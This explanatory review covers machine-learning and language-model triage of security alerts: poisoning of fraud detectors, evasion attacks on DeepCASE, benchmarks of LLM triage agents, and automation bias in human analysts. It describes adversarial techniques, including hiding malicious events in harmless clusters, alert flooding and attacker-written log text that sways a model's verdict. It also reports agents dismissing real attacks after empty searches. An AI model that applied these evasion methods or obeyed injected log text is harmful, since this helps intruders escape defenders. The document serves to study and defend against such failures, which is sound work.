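The table shows the total stolen from the 30 customers, in thousands of euros. Each figure is an average over three attack strategies, with retraining every two weeks. The attackers range from one who knows nothing about the bank's model to one who knows everything, including the defence.

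| Detector | Least informed, no defence | Least informed, with defence | Best informed, no defence | Best informed, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid that learns from analysts' feedback | 53 | 49 | 274 | 207 |
| Random forest | 55 | 4 | 294 | 89 |
| XGBoost | 187 | 1 | 424 | 102 |
| Logistic regression | 256 | 63 | 673 | 295 |
| Neural network | 267 | 114 | 502 | 326 |
| Support vector machine, which separates fraud from honest payments with one boundary | 291 | 25 | 920 | 247 |

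Without the defence, the bank eventually caught the less informed attackers in 53% to 91% of accounts, but often only after days or weeks of theft. The least informed attacker stole about five times as much when the bank used a support vector machine as when it used a random forest. As in the earlier evasion tests, knowing the model's features and retraining schedule did not consistently help attackers.

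Paladini and colleagues did not run the same attack against a model that the bank never retrained, so it is unclear how much of this damage came from poisoning rather than ordinary evasion. In the tests with the least informed attacker, the frauds that passed made up 0.01% to 0.02% of the bank's transfers, or roughly 55 to 113 payments. That seems like very little data to shift a model that covers tens of thousands of customers.

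The victims' payment histories may have mattered more. The models compare each payment with the customer's earlier ones, and an undetected fraud becomes part of that history. Later frauds then resemble the history more closely, even if the bank never retrains its models.

Retraining every week instead of every two weeks made little difference in most tests, which also suggests that retraining was not the main cause. In the one clear exception, the best-informed attacker stole almost twice as much from the bank with the neural network when that bank retrained weekly.

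The simulation also leaves out customer complaints. The least informed attacker took an average of about €8,500 per customer from the bank that used logistic regression, and many people would notice and report such a loss within two months. A bank that receives a complaint can stop the theft and correct the label, so a real bank would probably lose less than the simulated one. A SOC has no equally reliable source of corrections, because a wrongly closed alert may cause no visible loss for weeks.

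### What the bank's defence achieved

The proposed defence trains the model on examples of stealthy fraud before an attacker tries it. The bank turns random honest payments into artificial frauds. It keeps the amount and time, which a thief can imitate, and changes details that are harder to copy, such as the usual recipient. It then adds the artificial frauds that its current model misses to the training data, labelled as fraud, and retrains the model.

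Against the least informed attacker, this cut losses by 99% with XGBoost and 93% with the random forest. With the hybrid, it cut losses by only 6% on average, and in one test losses rose by 32%.

Small differences here may be due to chance, because each result is an average of only three runs with randomly chosen customers. Paladini and colleagues also tested two versions of a defence that looks for unusual payments in the training data. Neither helped consistently, probably because the attacker's payments were not unusual. Yet the amount stolen by the least informed attacker changed by between −19% and +46%, which the researchers attribute to the choice of victims. The hybrid's results are well within that range, but the large reductions for XGBoost and the random forest are outside it.

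The artificial frauds helped the bank stop first attempts much more than later ones. Once a fraud got through, the weekly amount stolen kept growing, in some cases faster than without the defence. By then the attacker usually had far fewer accounts to steal from, so the total was still lower.

The defence also increased false positives by 13% to 83%, depending on the model. This is a considerable drawback because the undefended models already flagged 4% to 9% of honest payments. If a bank handles a million honest payments and flags 5% of them, the defence would raise false alerts from 50,000 to between 56,500 and 91,500.

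The bank needs to start with a clean set of payments, which experts have to check by hand. The researchers also designed the artificial frauds with this type of attack in mind. They leave testing against attackers who adapt to the defence for later work, although even the best-informed attacker in their simulation stole less with the defence in place.

### Do attackers have to deceive the analysts?

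Turcotte and colleagues consider AACT at low risk from sophisticated attackers. They argue that an attacker would have to imitate harmless activity consistently and trick analysts into labelling the resulting alerts as benign, so the model would fail only because the analysts had been fooled first. They think a sophisticated attacker is much more likely to try to evade the detectors, so that there is no alert to score.

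Much of this is plausible, but an outsider cannot enter labels directly, does not normally see the scores, and risks discovery with every attempt. An attacker who can avoid triggering alerts also has no need to manipulate triage.

However, an attacker can benefit from mislabelled alerts without causing the mistakes or knowing about them. AACT missed two incidents outright, both because analysts had mislabelled alerts. Turcotte and colleagues do not suggest that anyone tricked the analysts, and they do not say how many wrong labels led to the misses.

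The low-risk argument also largely leaves out the risk from correct labels. An intrusion that happens to set off the same alert as a customer's nightly backup may get a low score, even though the analysts labeled the backup correctly and the intruder deceived nobody. The users and machines involved might still raise the score, but Turcotte and colleagues did not test how often they would.

For future work, the researchers suggest giving more weight to labels from experienced analysts and to decisions that several analysts have made independently. Either change would reduce the influence of a single mistake but wouldn't help much if the whole team shared a blind spot.

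### Attacks on DeepCASE

DeepCASE, a semi-automatic triage system that van Ede, Aghakhani and colleagues presented in *DEEPCASE* (2022), applies each human label to many events. It works as follows:

1. For each security event, the system collects up to ten earlier events on the same machine from the past day.
2. A neural network called the Context Builder learns to predict the event from the earlier ones. The weights it assigns to them indicate which ones are relevant.
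3. The system groups events with similar relevant context into clusters.
4. An analyst examines a few examples from each cluster and labels the whole cluster.
5. From then on, the system discards new events that match a harmless cluster and warns the analyst about those that match a malicious one. It passes everything else to the analyst.

In a test with data from 20 organisations, DeepCASE grouped 94% of the first month's two million events into 1,642 clusters. Analysts examined ten examples per cluster, so each example determined how about 115 events were treated. Over the following months, the system handled 87% of events automatically and underestimated the risk of fewer than one in 10,000 of them.

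This saves a lot of work, but one wrong cluster label can affect more than a thousand past events and any later ones that match. A small sample can easily produce a wrong label. If 1% of events in a cluster are malicious, there is about a 90% chance that all ten examples are harmless.

An attacker could try to create a new cluster of harmless events and later hide malicious ones in it. Van Ede and colleagues point out that events matching no known cluster always go to an analyst first, but their experiments did not test whether analysts would label such events correctly. AACT relies on the same analyst review for protection.

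An attacker can also surround a malicious event with others so that it matches an existing harmless cluster. By the researchers' count, this could work for 6.32% of clusters, because the rest have no harmless counterpart containing the same event. Clusters vary greatly in size, so the share of real attacks this method could help hide may be higher or lower. It would often hide only one step of a larger attack.

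Random tampering mostly made more work for analysts. In the researchers' simulation, replacing half of an event's context raised the share of events that DeepCASE could not handle from 20% to 36%, and replacing all of it raised the share to 98%.

A targeted attack can have a similar effect. Stoev's master's thesis at the University of Twente, *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks against DeepCASE* (2025), found that slight changes to the input can make the Context Builder predict the wrong event, which forces an analyst to step in. The attack adapts the Basic Iterative Method, an evasion method from image recognition that alters an input in small steps. It succeeded in 62.82% of cases on a set of computer system logs and in 93.83% on a dataset for testing intrusion detection. The University of Twente's *Master final project presentation* (2025) lists van Ede on the thesis committee, so at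 least one examiner knew the system well.

These success rates are high, but Stoev measured evasion, not poisoning. The attack changes no labels, and it succeeds when an analyst has to review the event, not when the system closes it as harmless. A single success therefore doesn't help an intruder who wants to stay hidden.

Many successes together would amount to alert flooding. Van Ede and colleagues acknowledge that DeepCASE has no countermeasure against this. They argue that a sudden surge would arouse suspicion and that, at worst, analysts would have as much work as without the system. But a team used to a much shorter queue may no longer have enough people to handle a surge.

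The events DeepCASE leaves to analysts can be the important ones. When Turcotte and colleagues tested the system on simulated alerts, about three-quarters of those it could not score belonged to attacks. Filling this part of the queue with extra work could delay review of the alerts that most need it.

The thesis shows that an attacker may be able to disrupt automated triage without deceiving an analyst. It does not refute the argument about AACT, a different system with no Context Builder to attack. The two problems could also combine. Turcotte and colleagues accept that analysts mislabel more alerts as their queue grows, so an attacker who creates enough work might get false "harmless" labels without having to imitate anything convincingly. Neither their tests nor those of van Ede and colleagues cover this combination.

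### Evidence from live systems

Turcotte and colleagues, Paladini and colleagues, and van Ede and colleagues report no documented case of anyone deliberately poisoning a live triage or fraud model. This is weak evidence that such poisoning does not happen. Ndichu and colleagues list resistance to attack and testing in real operations among the persistent gaps in research on alert screening. A SOC that discovers a wrong label will also often be unable to tell whether an intruder helped cause it.

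## How reliable are language-model agents at sorting alerts?

A scoring model such as Sophos's AACT uses the same set of features for every alert, while a triage agent chooses what to look up. The agent can check different logs for two alerts from the same rule, and its verdict depends on what it finds there.

### From alert to verdict

Suppose a detection tool raises an alert because a file server sent an unusual amount of data to an outside address at night. A triage agent would work roughly like this:

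1. It reads the alert, which gives the time, the server, the outside address and the rule that fired.
2. It plans a search. A nightly backup would explain the traffic, so it might ask for the server's connections at the same hour on earlier nights.
3. Ordinary software runs the query on the stored logs and returns any matching records.
4. The agent reads the records, or a summary if there are too many, and decides whether to search again.
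5. It closes the alert or passes it to an analyst, with a written explanation.

Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, built an agent that repeats this loop of planning, searching and summarising until it finds an answer, gives up or runs out of attempts. They tested 11 models on 25 incidents from training sites for junior analysts, and the best model fully solved only eight. Each incident came with about nine questions, and a model had to answer all of them correctly to solve it. A model that answered 88% of the questions correctly, with its mistakes spread at random, would therefore solve about eight of the 25. These were full investigations of known attacks, which are harder than deciding whether to close one alert.

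A fixed scoring model gives the same score whenever the features are the same, and engineers can replay hundreds of thousands of past alerts to see what each threshold would miss. An agent given the same alert twice may search differently the second time and reach another verdict. Some agents attach a confidence figure, but the model generates that figure as part of its answer. Unless somebody has checked such figures against outcomes, a figure of 0.9 can't be taken to mean that nine in ten such verdicts are right.

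In return, an agent can test an explanation, such as the backup, even if none of the score's features describes it. It also doesn't need alerts the SOC has already labelled, so analysts' mistakes don't affect its verdicts unless it looks up their past decisions.

### Missed attacks in ALERT-BENCH

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can find the evidence they need. Its benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, replays four days of recorded network activity through Wazuh, an open-source program that raises alerts. Of the 1,247 alerts in the sample, 225 come from a multi-stage attack and 1,022 from harmless activity. The agent receives one alert, may search the surrounding records, and must then escalate the alert to an analyst or dismiss it.

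The researchers compared five existing ways of organising an agent's work and later added their own method, AIDA. All six used the same search tools and the same model, GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025. The two figures marked "about" are calculated from the study's other counts.

| Approach | How the agent works | Attack alerts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then decides | 40.4% |
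| ReAct | Uses each result to choose the next search, up to five times | about 52% |
| Self-Consistency | Investigates three times and takes the majority verdict | 54.2% |
| Self-Refine | Criticises its own verdict and revises it | about 51% |
| Chain-of-Verification | Writes and answers questions to check its verdict, then revises it | 70.2% |
| AIDA | Proposes, challenges and decides in separate steps | 3.1% |

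The five existing approaches sent between 8.5% and 14.0% of alerts to analysts. This was too few to include every attack, since attacks made up 18% of the sample.

Analysts may still notice an intrusion when some of its alerts are missed. Even the worst approach escalated 67 alerts from the attack, which would probably have been enough.

Extra computation did not help. Chain-of-Verification processed more than six times as much text as Direct-Prompt and missed far more attacks. Its self-review corrected 25 wrong verdicts but made 132 correct ones wrong, mostly by dismissing attacks it had been about to escalate. Self-Refine corrected 16 verdicts and made 79 wrong, mostly by escalating harmless alerts. In 74 of those 95 changed verdicts, it had found no new record and had only reinterpreted the same evidence.

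The approaches often missed different attacks, and only 26 of the 225 attack alerts (about 12%) were missed by all five. A SOC that escalated an alert whenever any of the five did would catch the other 199, but it would also send analysts 143 harmless alerts and pay for five investigations of every alert.

### When a search finds nothing

Across the five approaches, 211 of the 602 missed attacks came from investigations in which every search returned no records. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when it found no records and 30.3% when at least one search returned records. The figures for Direct-Prompt were 80.0% and 27.6%.

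An empty result shows only that nothing matched that query. The agent may have looked at the wrong hour, searched for a detail that appears only once, or asked about activity the network does not log. In the file server example, finding no earlier connections to the outside address would not show that the transfer was harmless and, if anything, would count against the backup explanation.

The agents nevertheless closed alerts after finding nothing, and this usually looked successful because most alerts were harmless. Of the alerts they closed this way, 937 were harmless and 211 were the missed attacks. Attacks made up 18.4% of these dismissals, almost exactly their share of the whole sample, so closing an alert after an empty search was about as safe as closing one picked at random.

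Longer investigations could lead to worse decisions. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when none of its searches came back empty, but only 11.9% after two empty results. Some of that difference may arise because alerts with few related records are harder to judge. However, Direct-Prompt and ReAct escalated similar numbers of the 120 attack alerts for which both found records (85 and 79). ReAct did worse overall partly because it more often ended up with no records.

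The agents also made about as many searches before dismissing an alert as before escalating one, although nobody may check a dismissal. In four of the five approaches, the agents had found fewer records before dismissing than before escalating. An intruder can benefit from this without manipulating the agent if the attack happens to leave few traces in the logs that the agent searches.

Empty searches explain only about a third of the missed attacks. In the other 391, the agent found some records but still reached the wrong verdict.

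### How AIDA changes the investigation

AIDA divides the work into four roles. A language model fills three of them, each with its own instructions and its own view of the evidence:

- The Strategist plans the searches and commits to a proposed verdict, citing the records that support it.
- The Executor is ordinary software. It runs the searches and notes whether each one found records, found nothing or failed.
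- The Adversary receives the proposed verdict and the evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning. It looks for unsupported claims and missing information.
- The Judge makes the final decision or asks for a specific piece of missing evidence, which starts another round. There can be up to three rounds, with five searches in each.

Closing an alert requires stronger evidence than escalating it. The Judge should dismiss an alert only if the evidence supports a harmless explanation or the investigation was thorough enough to justify closing it. An empty search normally counts as a gap in the evidence. AIDA made about twice as many searches before dismissing an alert as before escalating one, and it never decided on an attack alert without finding at least one record.

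On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed seven attack alerts and sent about 230 alerts (18.4% of the total) to analysts. Only 12 of those sent to analysts were harmless. Each alert took about 13 seconds and cost 11 cents.

The debate between the roles did not cause the fall in missed attacks. With GPT-4.1, every investigation ended after one round. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time correctly closing a harmless alert that the Strategist had marked for escalation. The Strategist had already missed the same seven attacks that the Judge missed.

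A smaller test on 300 alerts had a similar result. The Strategist alone caught 50 of 54 attack alerts, with five false positives. The full system also caught 50, with one false positive, but processed more than five times as much text. The review shortened the queue by reducing false positives, but the improvement in detection came from the Strategist.

The Strategist's instructions may explain much of its advantage. They tell the model that missing an attack is far worse than escalating needlessly, that it should try other searches when one finds little, and that the alert itself may contain the only evidence of a network scan. Tsegai and colleagues adjusted the instructions using 170 other alerts from the same four days.

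In *CORTEX*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025) also found fewer false alarms when they divided the work among agents, this time on alerts from real organisations. Their system sends each alert to agents that specialise in, for example, unusual logins or new accounts, and another agent combines the findings. The false-positive rate was 14.2%, compared with 24.9% for a single agent with the same tools, but the median time per alert rose from 45 seconds to two and a half minutes. The main results include no separate rate of missed attacks. Several of the researchers work for Fluency Security.

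### What the ALERT-BENCH sample can show

AIDA's low rate of missed attacks is weaker evidence of its ability to sort alerts than it seems. Two detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts, and neither fired on any harmless activity in the sample. A SOC would have done slightly better than AIDA by escalating every alert from those two rules and closing all the others, missing five attack alerts and producing no false positives.

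Nobody could have known this in advance, and the same rules might often fire on harmless errors on another network. But it means the benchmark mostly tests whether an agent recognises someone scanning a web server. The hint in the Strategist's instructions fits that task very well. A busy SOC might deliberately close many scanning alerts, which were common at the Illinois computing centre described earlier.

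The five remaining attack alerts matter more to a defender, and AIDA caught only one of them. It missed all three alerts about scans of other services and one of the two about the intruder gaining administrator rights. Five alerts are too few to estimate a rate, but these misses are a reason not to apply the 3.1% to later stages of an intrusion.

Tsegai and colleagues also ran AIDA on 337 alerts from a second recorded attack with more varied activity. It caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms. For the missed alert, the Strategist searched for a web address that appeared only once in a long series of requests and found only the original alert. All three model roles then agreed to close it. A reviewer who sees the same incomplete evidence can easily repeat the mistake.

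Even an agent this accurate can send analysts mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. AIDA escalated about 1.2% of the harmless alerts in the main test. If it kept the same error rates on 100,000 alerts that included 100 attacks, it would catch about 97 attacks and raise nearly 1,200 false alarms. Only about 8% of the alerts reaching analysts would be real attacks, though the queue would still be almost 99% shorter.

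Results depended heavily on the model. With AIDA's instructions, Llama 3.1 8B caught five of the 54 attack alerts in the smaller test, while Qwen3.5 9B, a newer model of about the same size, caught 50, matching GPT-4.1. Gemma4 31B caught all 54 but raised 31 false alarms. GPT-4.1 is well behind the best models of late 2026, so the existing approaches' miss rate of 40% to 70% is not a reliable estimate for current products.

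### A verdict with and without the logs

Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, tested how much an investigation adds to the information that comes with an alert. They took two half-hour periods from a web server's logs, one during an attack and one when nothing was wrong. They invented one vague alert, "Suspicious behaviour", for both periods and asked four models for a verdict 100 times.

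In runs without an investigation, the model received only the alert and a short summary of network events, such as the most common warnings and addresses. None of the 400 runs on the attack period produced the verdict "malicious". The researchers say these runs were wrongly classified as benign, but by their own counts about two-thirds of the verdicts were "uncertain". Gemma 3 returned "benign" every time, during the attack and outside it.

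The workflow gave the models a structured way to collect more evidence. In the first call, the model chose from a menu of prepared searches, picked keywords to look for in the text logs, and could write one database query of its own. Ordinary software then ran the searches within fixed limits. In the second call, the model summarised the results, and in the third it gave a verdict or asked for one more round. The table shows the verdicts out of 100 runs.

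| Model | Attack period: malicious / uncertain / benign | Quiet period: malicious / uncertain / benign |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
| Qwen3 30B | 95 / 2 / 3 | 1 / 14 / 85 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 94 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 10 / 89 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81 / 15 / 4 | 0 / 48 / 52 |

GPT-5-mini recognised the attack every time but never cleared the quiet period. If a SOC sent every uncertain case to an analyst, this model would save no work. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024, would be more useful under that rule because it never called the attack benign and closed 89% of the harmless runs.

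These percentages measure how consistently each model judged the same two situations, not how often it would recognise a different attack. This attack was also fairly easy to spot once a model had the logs, which contained 286 failed logins for one account. The instructions listed repeated login failures among the signs to look for and gave "failure" as an example keyword. Still, the experiment shows that a model can fail simply because it wasn't given the relevant records.

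### False alarms in AuditBench

When researchers give models the logs directly, the models can err in the opposite direction. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) presents AuditBench, a set of 51 scenarios with detailed logs of what ran on a computer. For triage, a model reads the logs in segments of about 400 lines and judges whether each segment shows an attack, without having to search for anything.

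On scenarios from a large public dataset, all five models caught all five attacks. They differed greatly on the 145 segments of harmless activity:

| Model | Harmless segments flagged as attacks |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 116 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 115 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 24 |
| GPT-5 | 12 |
| GPT-5 mini | 12 |

The perfect detection rate is weak evidence that the two Gemini models recognised the attacks. An attack counts as caught if the model flags any segment of its scenario, and each scenario has three to seven segments. A program that flagged 80% of segments at random would have about a 99% chance of catching all five attacks. A program that flagged segments at random only as often as GPT-5 flagged harmless ones would have about a 0.5% chance, so GPT-5's result is much stronger evidence that the model recognised the attacks.

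Anand and colleagues examined 19 false alarms that at least four of the models had raised. In 18 of them, the models' explanations relied heavily on suspicious-looking names of programs, scripts or scheduled tasks, and in 17 on the sequence of events. One model treated a task as strong evidence of an attack because its name suggested that it deleted logs. Four of the 19 were hard to judge without knowing the organisation. In one, someone had switched off a system integrity check, which the dataset's publishers had labelled harmless but a real SOC might well want to see.

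### Why the studies err in different directions

Part of the difference comes from what each study gave the model. In ALERT-BENCH, a model starts with one short alert and sees little else unless its searches succeed. If they fail, it has nothing suspicious to report, and the alert looks harmless. In AuditBench, it receives hundreds of lines of detailed activity and has to determine whether they contain an attack. Ordinary computers run many oddly named scripts, so a model that looks for something suspicious will usually find it.

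Results also depend on which answers a test permits. ALERT-BENCH forces a choice between escalating and dismissing, while the workflow tested by Eilertsen and colleagues also allows "uncertain". GPT-5-mini looked overcautious in that workflow, answering "uncertain" for every harmless run. But the same model looked careless in a second part of AuditBench, which used attacks the researchers had staged themselves. It flagged none of the 21 harmless segments there, but missed three of the five attacks.

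The studies also used different models, instructions and attacks, so they do not show how much each of these contributes. A SOC that wants to know which way its own agent errs has to test the whole setup, including the searches the agent can make and how uncertain cases are handled. The effect of changing the instructions can depend on the model. In AuditBench, a revised prompt greatly improved Llama 4 Maverick's triage results but worsened Gemini 2.5 Flash's.

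### Trust in a tool's assurances

Triage agents also read the conclusions of other software, such as a reputation service that lists an address as clean or an inventory that lists a server as a test machine. Some will be wrong. The best evidence on how models handle such errors comes from code review, not alert triage. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked models to decide whether C and C++ code contained a security flaw, and gave them notes from an analysis program. Some notes incorrectly listed a safety check as present, and others incorrectly listed one as missing.

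The false assurances did more harm than the false alarms. In five of the 11 model set-ups, they significantly reduced the share of real flaws found, by 11 to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same code. The false alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any set-up, and sometimes improved it because the model searched for the supposedly missing check and found it.

DeepSeek's chat model disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao explicitly asked it to check each claim, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. It could therefore refute most of the false assurances, but usually didn't unless asked to check them. This gap between false alarms and false assurances is common but not universal. Qwen-Plus, one of the other models, disputed false assurances slightly more often than false alarms.

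If triage agents behave similarly, a wrong "known safe" label is more dangerous than a wrong warning, because the agent will tend to investigate the warning but accept the label. Text that an attacker has written into the logs can also sway a model's verdict. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) found this in *Poisoning the Watchtower* with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model released in July 2024.

Telling the model to be sceptical did not reliably help. In the code-review experiments, an instruction to treat assurances as unverified claims raised accuracy under false assurances by 18 points at first, but by only 8 points on new code, which was not statistically significant. Checking each claim in a separate step and then showing the model which ones the code contradicted worked better. With this method, DeepSeek's chat model found 66% of the flaws in 300 new pairs of flawed and repaired code despite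 false assurances, up from 54%. The gain for Qwen-Plus was half as large and may have been due to chance.

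## Do human reviewers catch what the score gets wrong?

People can correct a wrong score only if they look at the event. Nobody looks at an alert that software closes automatically, and an analyst may run out of time before reaching one that a low score has put near the bottom of the queue. If an alert comes with a machine's verdict, the analyst may accept the verdict without checking it.

In an invented example, a score wrongly rates 100 attacks as harmless. Software closes the alerts for 70 of them. Another 20 go to the bottom of a queue, where analysts open one alert in four and recognise 80% of the attacks they open, so they catch 4. The last 10 reach an analyst with the label "probably harmless", and analysts recognise 5 of them. In total, analysts catch 9 of the 100 attacks. If they recognised every attack they opened, they would still catch only 15.

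*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) compares full human review with automation in a simulation of 73 attacks over two days. When a person reviewed every alert, the simulated SOC contained 32 attacks in a median of about 29 minutes and needed 76 reviews a day. Under the automated policy, a language model cut off the affected machine or account if it was at least 80% confident of an attack, closed alerts it judged harmless, and sent the rest to a person. This policy contained 17 attacks in a median of about 9 minutes and needed only six reviews a day. Some of the other attacks were missed because the model closed their alerts. The human reviewers were also simulated, so these results are weak evidence of how well real analysts judge alerts.

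### A trial of Microsoft's phishing agent

The best evidence on real analysts concerns emails that employees report as suspicious. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested how Microsoft's agent for triaging these emails affected 167 professional security analysts from outside the company. Bono works for Microsoft, which markets the agent as a way for security teams to handle more reports.

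Each analyst classified 25 emails, five of them malicious. Bono assigned the analysts at random to three groups:

- The control group (52 people) saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- The full-access group (56 people) saw the emails the agent had flagged first, along with its verdicts and reasons. Bono told them that about 80% of its "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct.
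- The unaware group (59 people) saw the emails in the same order as the full-access group, but did not know that an agent had arranged them and saw no verdicts or reasons.

In the main result, analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group, but this figure is partly calculated. The full-access group reviewed all 25 emails, and Bono then worked out how productive they would have been if they had reviewed only the flagged ones, as users of the actual product do. The calculation assumes that the agent makes no mistakes and that about 12% of reported emails are malicious, as in the original sample of 93. If 20% are malicious and the agent has a precision and recall of 80%, the ratio falls to 3.1.

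Most of the gain comes from removing harmless emails. If 12% of emails are malicious, an analyst opens about 8.5 on average to find one. With a perfect filter, every email opened would be malicious, so the analyst would find 8.5 times as many per email opened without working faster or judging better. The measured gain is smaller because analysts took longer over each email that the agent had flagged. Bono applied the same calculation to the unaware group and found that ordering the queue and hiding the emails judged harmless accounted for 83% of the gain, while the verdicts and reasons accounted for the other 17%.

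The trial does not show what ordering alone would achieve. Every analyst worked through the whole queue, so nobody missed an attack by stopping early. The order could matter much more in a SOC that never finishes its queue.

Accuracy improved mainly because analysts raised fewer false alarms. In the control group, only 42% of the emails that analysts called malicious were malicious. This rose to 88% with an agent that had 80% precision and recall, and to 100% with a perfect agent. Analysts found 79% of the malicious emails in the control group, 88% with the perfect agent and 70% with the less accurate one. After adjusting for experience, Bono estimated the drop with the less accurate agent at about 4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and concluded that the productivity gain did not reduce protection. However, with little more than 50 people in each group, a real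 drop of that size could easily go undetected.

### When the agent was wrong

The agent had classified all 93 original emails correctly, so Bono had to invent its mistakes. For some malicious emails, he changed the verdict to "not malicious" and added reasons taken from a similar harmless email. For some harmless ones, he did the reverse. Each queue contained one mistake of each kind.

The table shows how often analysts called an email malicious.

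| Email and agent's verdict | Full access | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, agent correct | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious, agent said harmless | 54% | 83% |
| Harmless, agent correct | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless, agent said malicious | 54% | 48% |

When the agent wrongly cleared a malicious email, 46% of the analysts who saw the verdict missed the attack, compared with 17% of the control group. A "harmless" verdict made analysts 21 percentage points less likely to call an email malicious when it was correct and 29 points less likely when it was wrong, so they seem to have had little ability to tell when the agent was mistaken.

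"Malicious" verdicts had a much smaller effect, and neither difference was statistically significant. Bono concludes that analysts did not accept these verdicts without scrutiny, and notes that they spent about 50% more time on malicious emails than the control group did. Attackers benefit from the verdicts that analysts did tend to follow.

The difference in missed attacks was about 26 of 56 people against 9 of 52. The order of the emails may explain part of it, since the full-access group always saw the wrongly cleared email after the five flagged ones. The unaware group saw the same order without the verdicts, but Bono does not report how many of them missed that email. The invented mistakes may also have been unusually convincing, because he made sure the reasons did not obviously contradict the email.

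Following the "harmless" verdicts also helped reviewers avoid an average of about four false alarms per queue among the 19 emails that the agent had correctly cleared, but it led them to miss an extra 0.29 attacks per queue. On these figures, showing the verdicts does more harm than good if a missed attack is more than about 14 times as harmful as a false alarm.

Bono argues that there is little point in showing analysts the emails the agent judged "harmless", because they mostly agree with those verdicts. This supports the way the product already works. But the analysts caught 54% of the attacks that the agent had wrongly cleared, and a system that hides these emails catches none of them. Checking the 20 cleared emails in each queue took about 37 minutes (the paper gives the times per email in seconds, but only minutes are plausible), so each additional attack caught required a little over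 an hour of work. If the agent were wrong about one cleared email in 100 instead of one in 20, each would require nearly six hours. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage a successful phishing email can do.

### How general is automation bias?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. Liu and Gao summarise earlier research that distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the system did not flag it. Both can help an attacker. An analyst may accept a wrong "harmless" verdict, or overlook an alert because nothing marked it as urgent.

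The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants checked suggestions from an AI system. They corrected wrong suggestions less often when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. If analysts can close an alert with one click but have to write a report to escalate it, the extra effort may likewise discourage them from disagreeing with a "harmless" verdict. The tendency to accept wrong suggestions also varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

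Experts do not always show automation bias. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found that studies contradict one another on the bias, including among people with expertise in the subject. They list a 2020 paper by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova as finding little or no evidence of it. That paper examined a child-protection hotline where a software fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval.

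Having other evidence doesn't by itself explain why the hotline staff did better than Bono's analysts. The staff could compare the score with what they knew about the case, but the analysts could also consult material including the full text of each email, its attachments and screenshots of the pages it linked to. The analysts were using the agent for the first time, though, and their pay depended on speed as well as accuracy, which may have encouraged them to accept a plausible verdict.

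It is not clear that experience protects against the bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, cites earlier work in which less experienced doctors more often changed their diagnosis when a system disagreed. In Bono's trial, however, analysts with less than a year of experience found 8 to 9 percentage points more of the malicious emails than others, perhaps, he suggests, because junior analysts get more practice with reported emails. That result concerns accuracy in general, not resistance to wrong advice, but it suggests that practice at the task may matter more than years in the job.

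The evidence on time pressure is also mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites one study in which people relied more on automation when they were short of time and another in which they relied on it less. Rushed analysts in a SOC therefore may not always defer to the machine, but they will have less time to check whether it is wrong.

### Do reasons and confidence figures help?

Showing the reasons for a verdict can make people more likely to trust it when it is wrong, according to research summarised by Liu and Gao. Explanations reduce this over-reliance when checking the machine's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A link to the log entry that supports a claim may therefore help more than a paragraph of fluent reasoning. Asking people to decide before they see the machine's answer also reduces over-reliance, but it saves less time.

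The trial of Microsoft's agent shows that a plausible reason doesn't reliably protect analysts from a wrong verdict. It doesn't show whether reasons help, because the full-access group saw the verdicts and reasons together.

Confidence figures cause a different problem, because the right response to an alert depends on the cost of each kind of mistake as well as the probability of an attack. If a missed attack costs ten times as much as a needless escalation, escalating is worthwhile whenever the probability of an attack is above 1/11, or about 9%. But an analyst who sees "30% likely to be malicious" may read it as "probably harmless" and close the alert.

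In a simulation on a public set of network traffic, *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) compared three rules for escalating an alert: a score of at least 50%, a score of at least 70%, and a corrected probability above the 9% threshold. The 70% rule represents analysts who trust the displayed confidence too much. It missed more attacks than the 50% rule, as it was bound to, since a stricter rule can never catch more attacks with the same scores. No analysts took part, so the simulation shows how much harm such behaviour would do but not whether a confidence display causes it.

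### Why SOCs adopt tools they distrust

Many practitioners are adopting language models despite worrying about over-reliance on them. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC workers who had used language models. The interviews took place between January 2025 and April 2026 and covered 17 organisations. When asked to rate five risks, including invented facts and leaks of sensitive data, almost all the participants gave over-reliance the highest rating, mainly because it could let real attacks through.

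A few people admitted that they did not always check a model's output. They blamed heavy workloads, tiredness and habit, and said that people feel less responsible for a decision they share with a machine. One SOC manager said a team might skip one review because the tool had worked well so far, then skip another, and gradually leave more decisions to the model without noticing.

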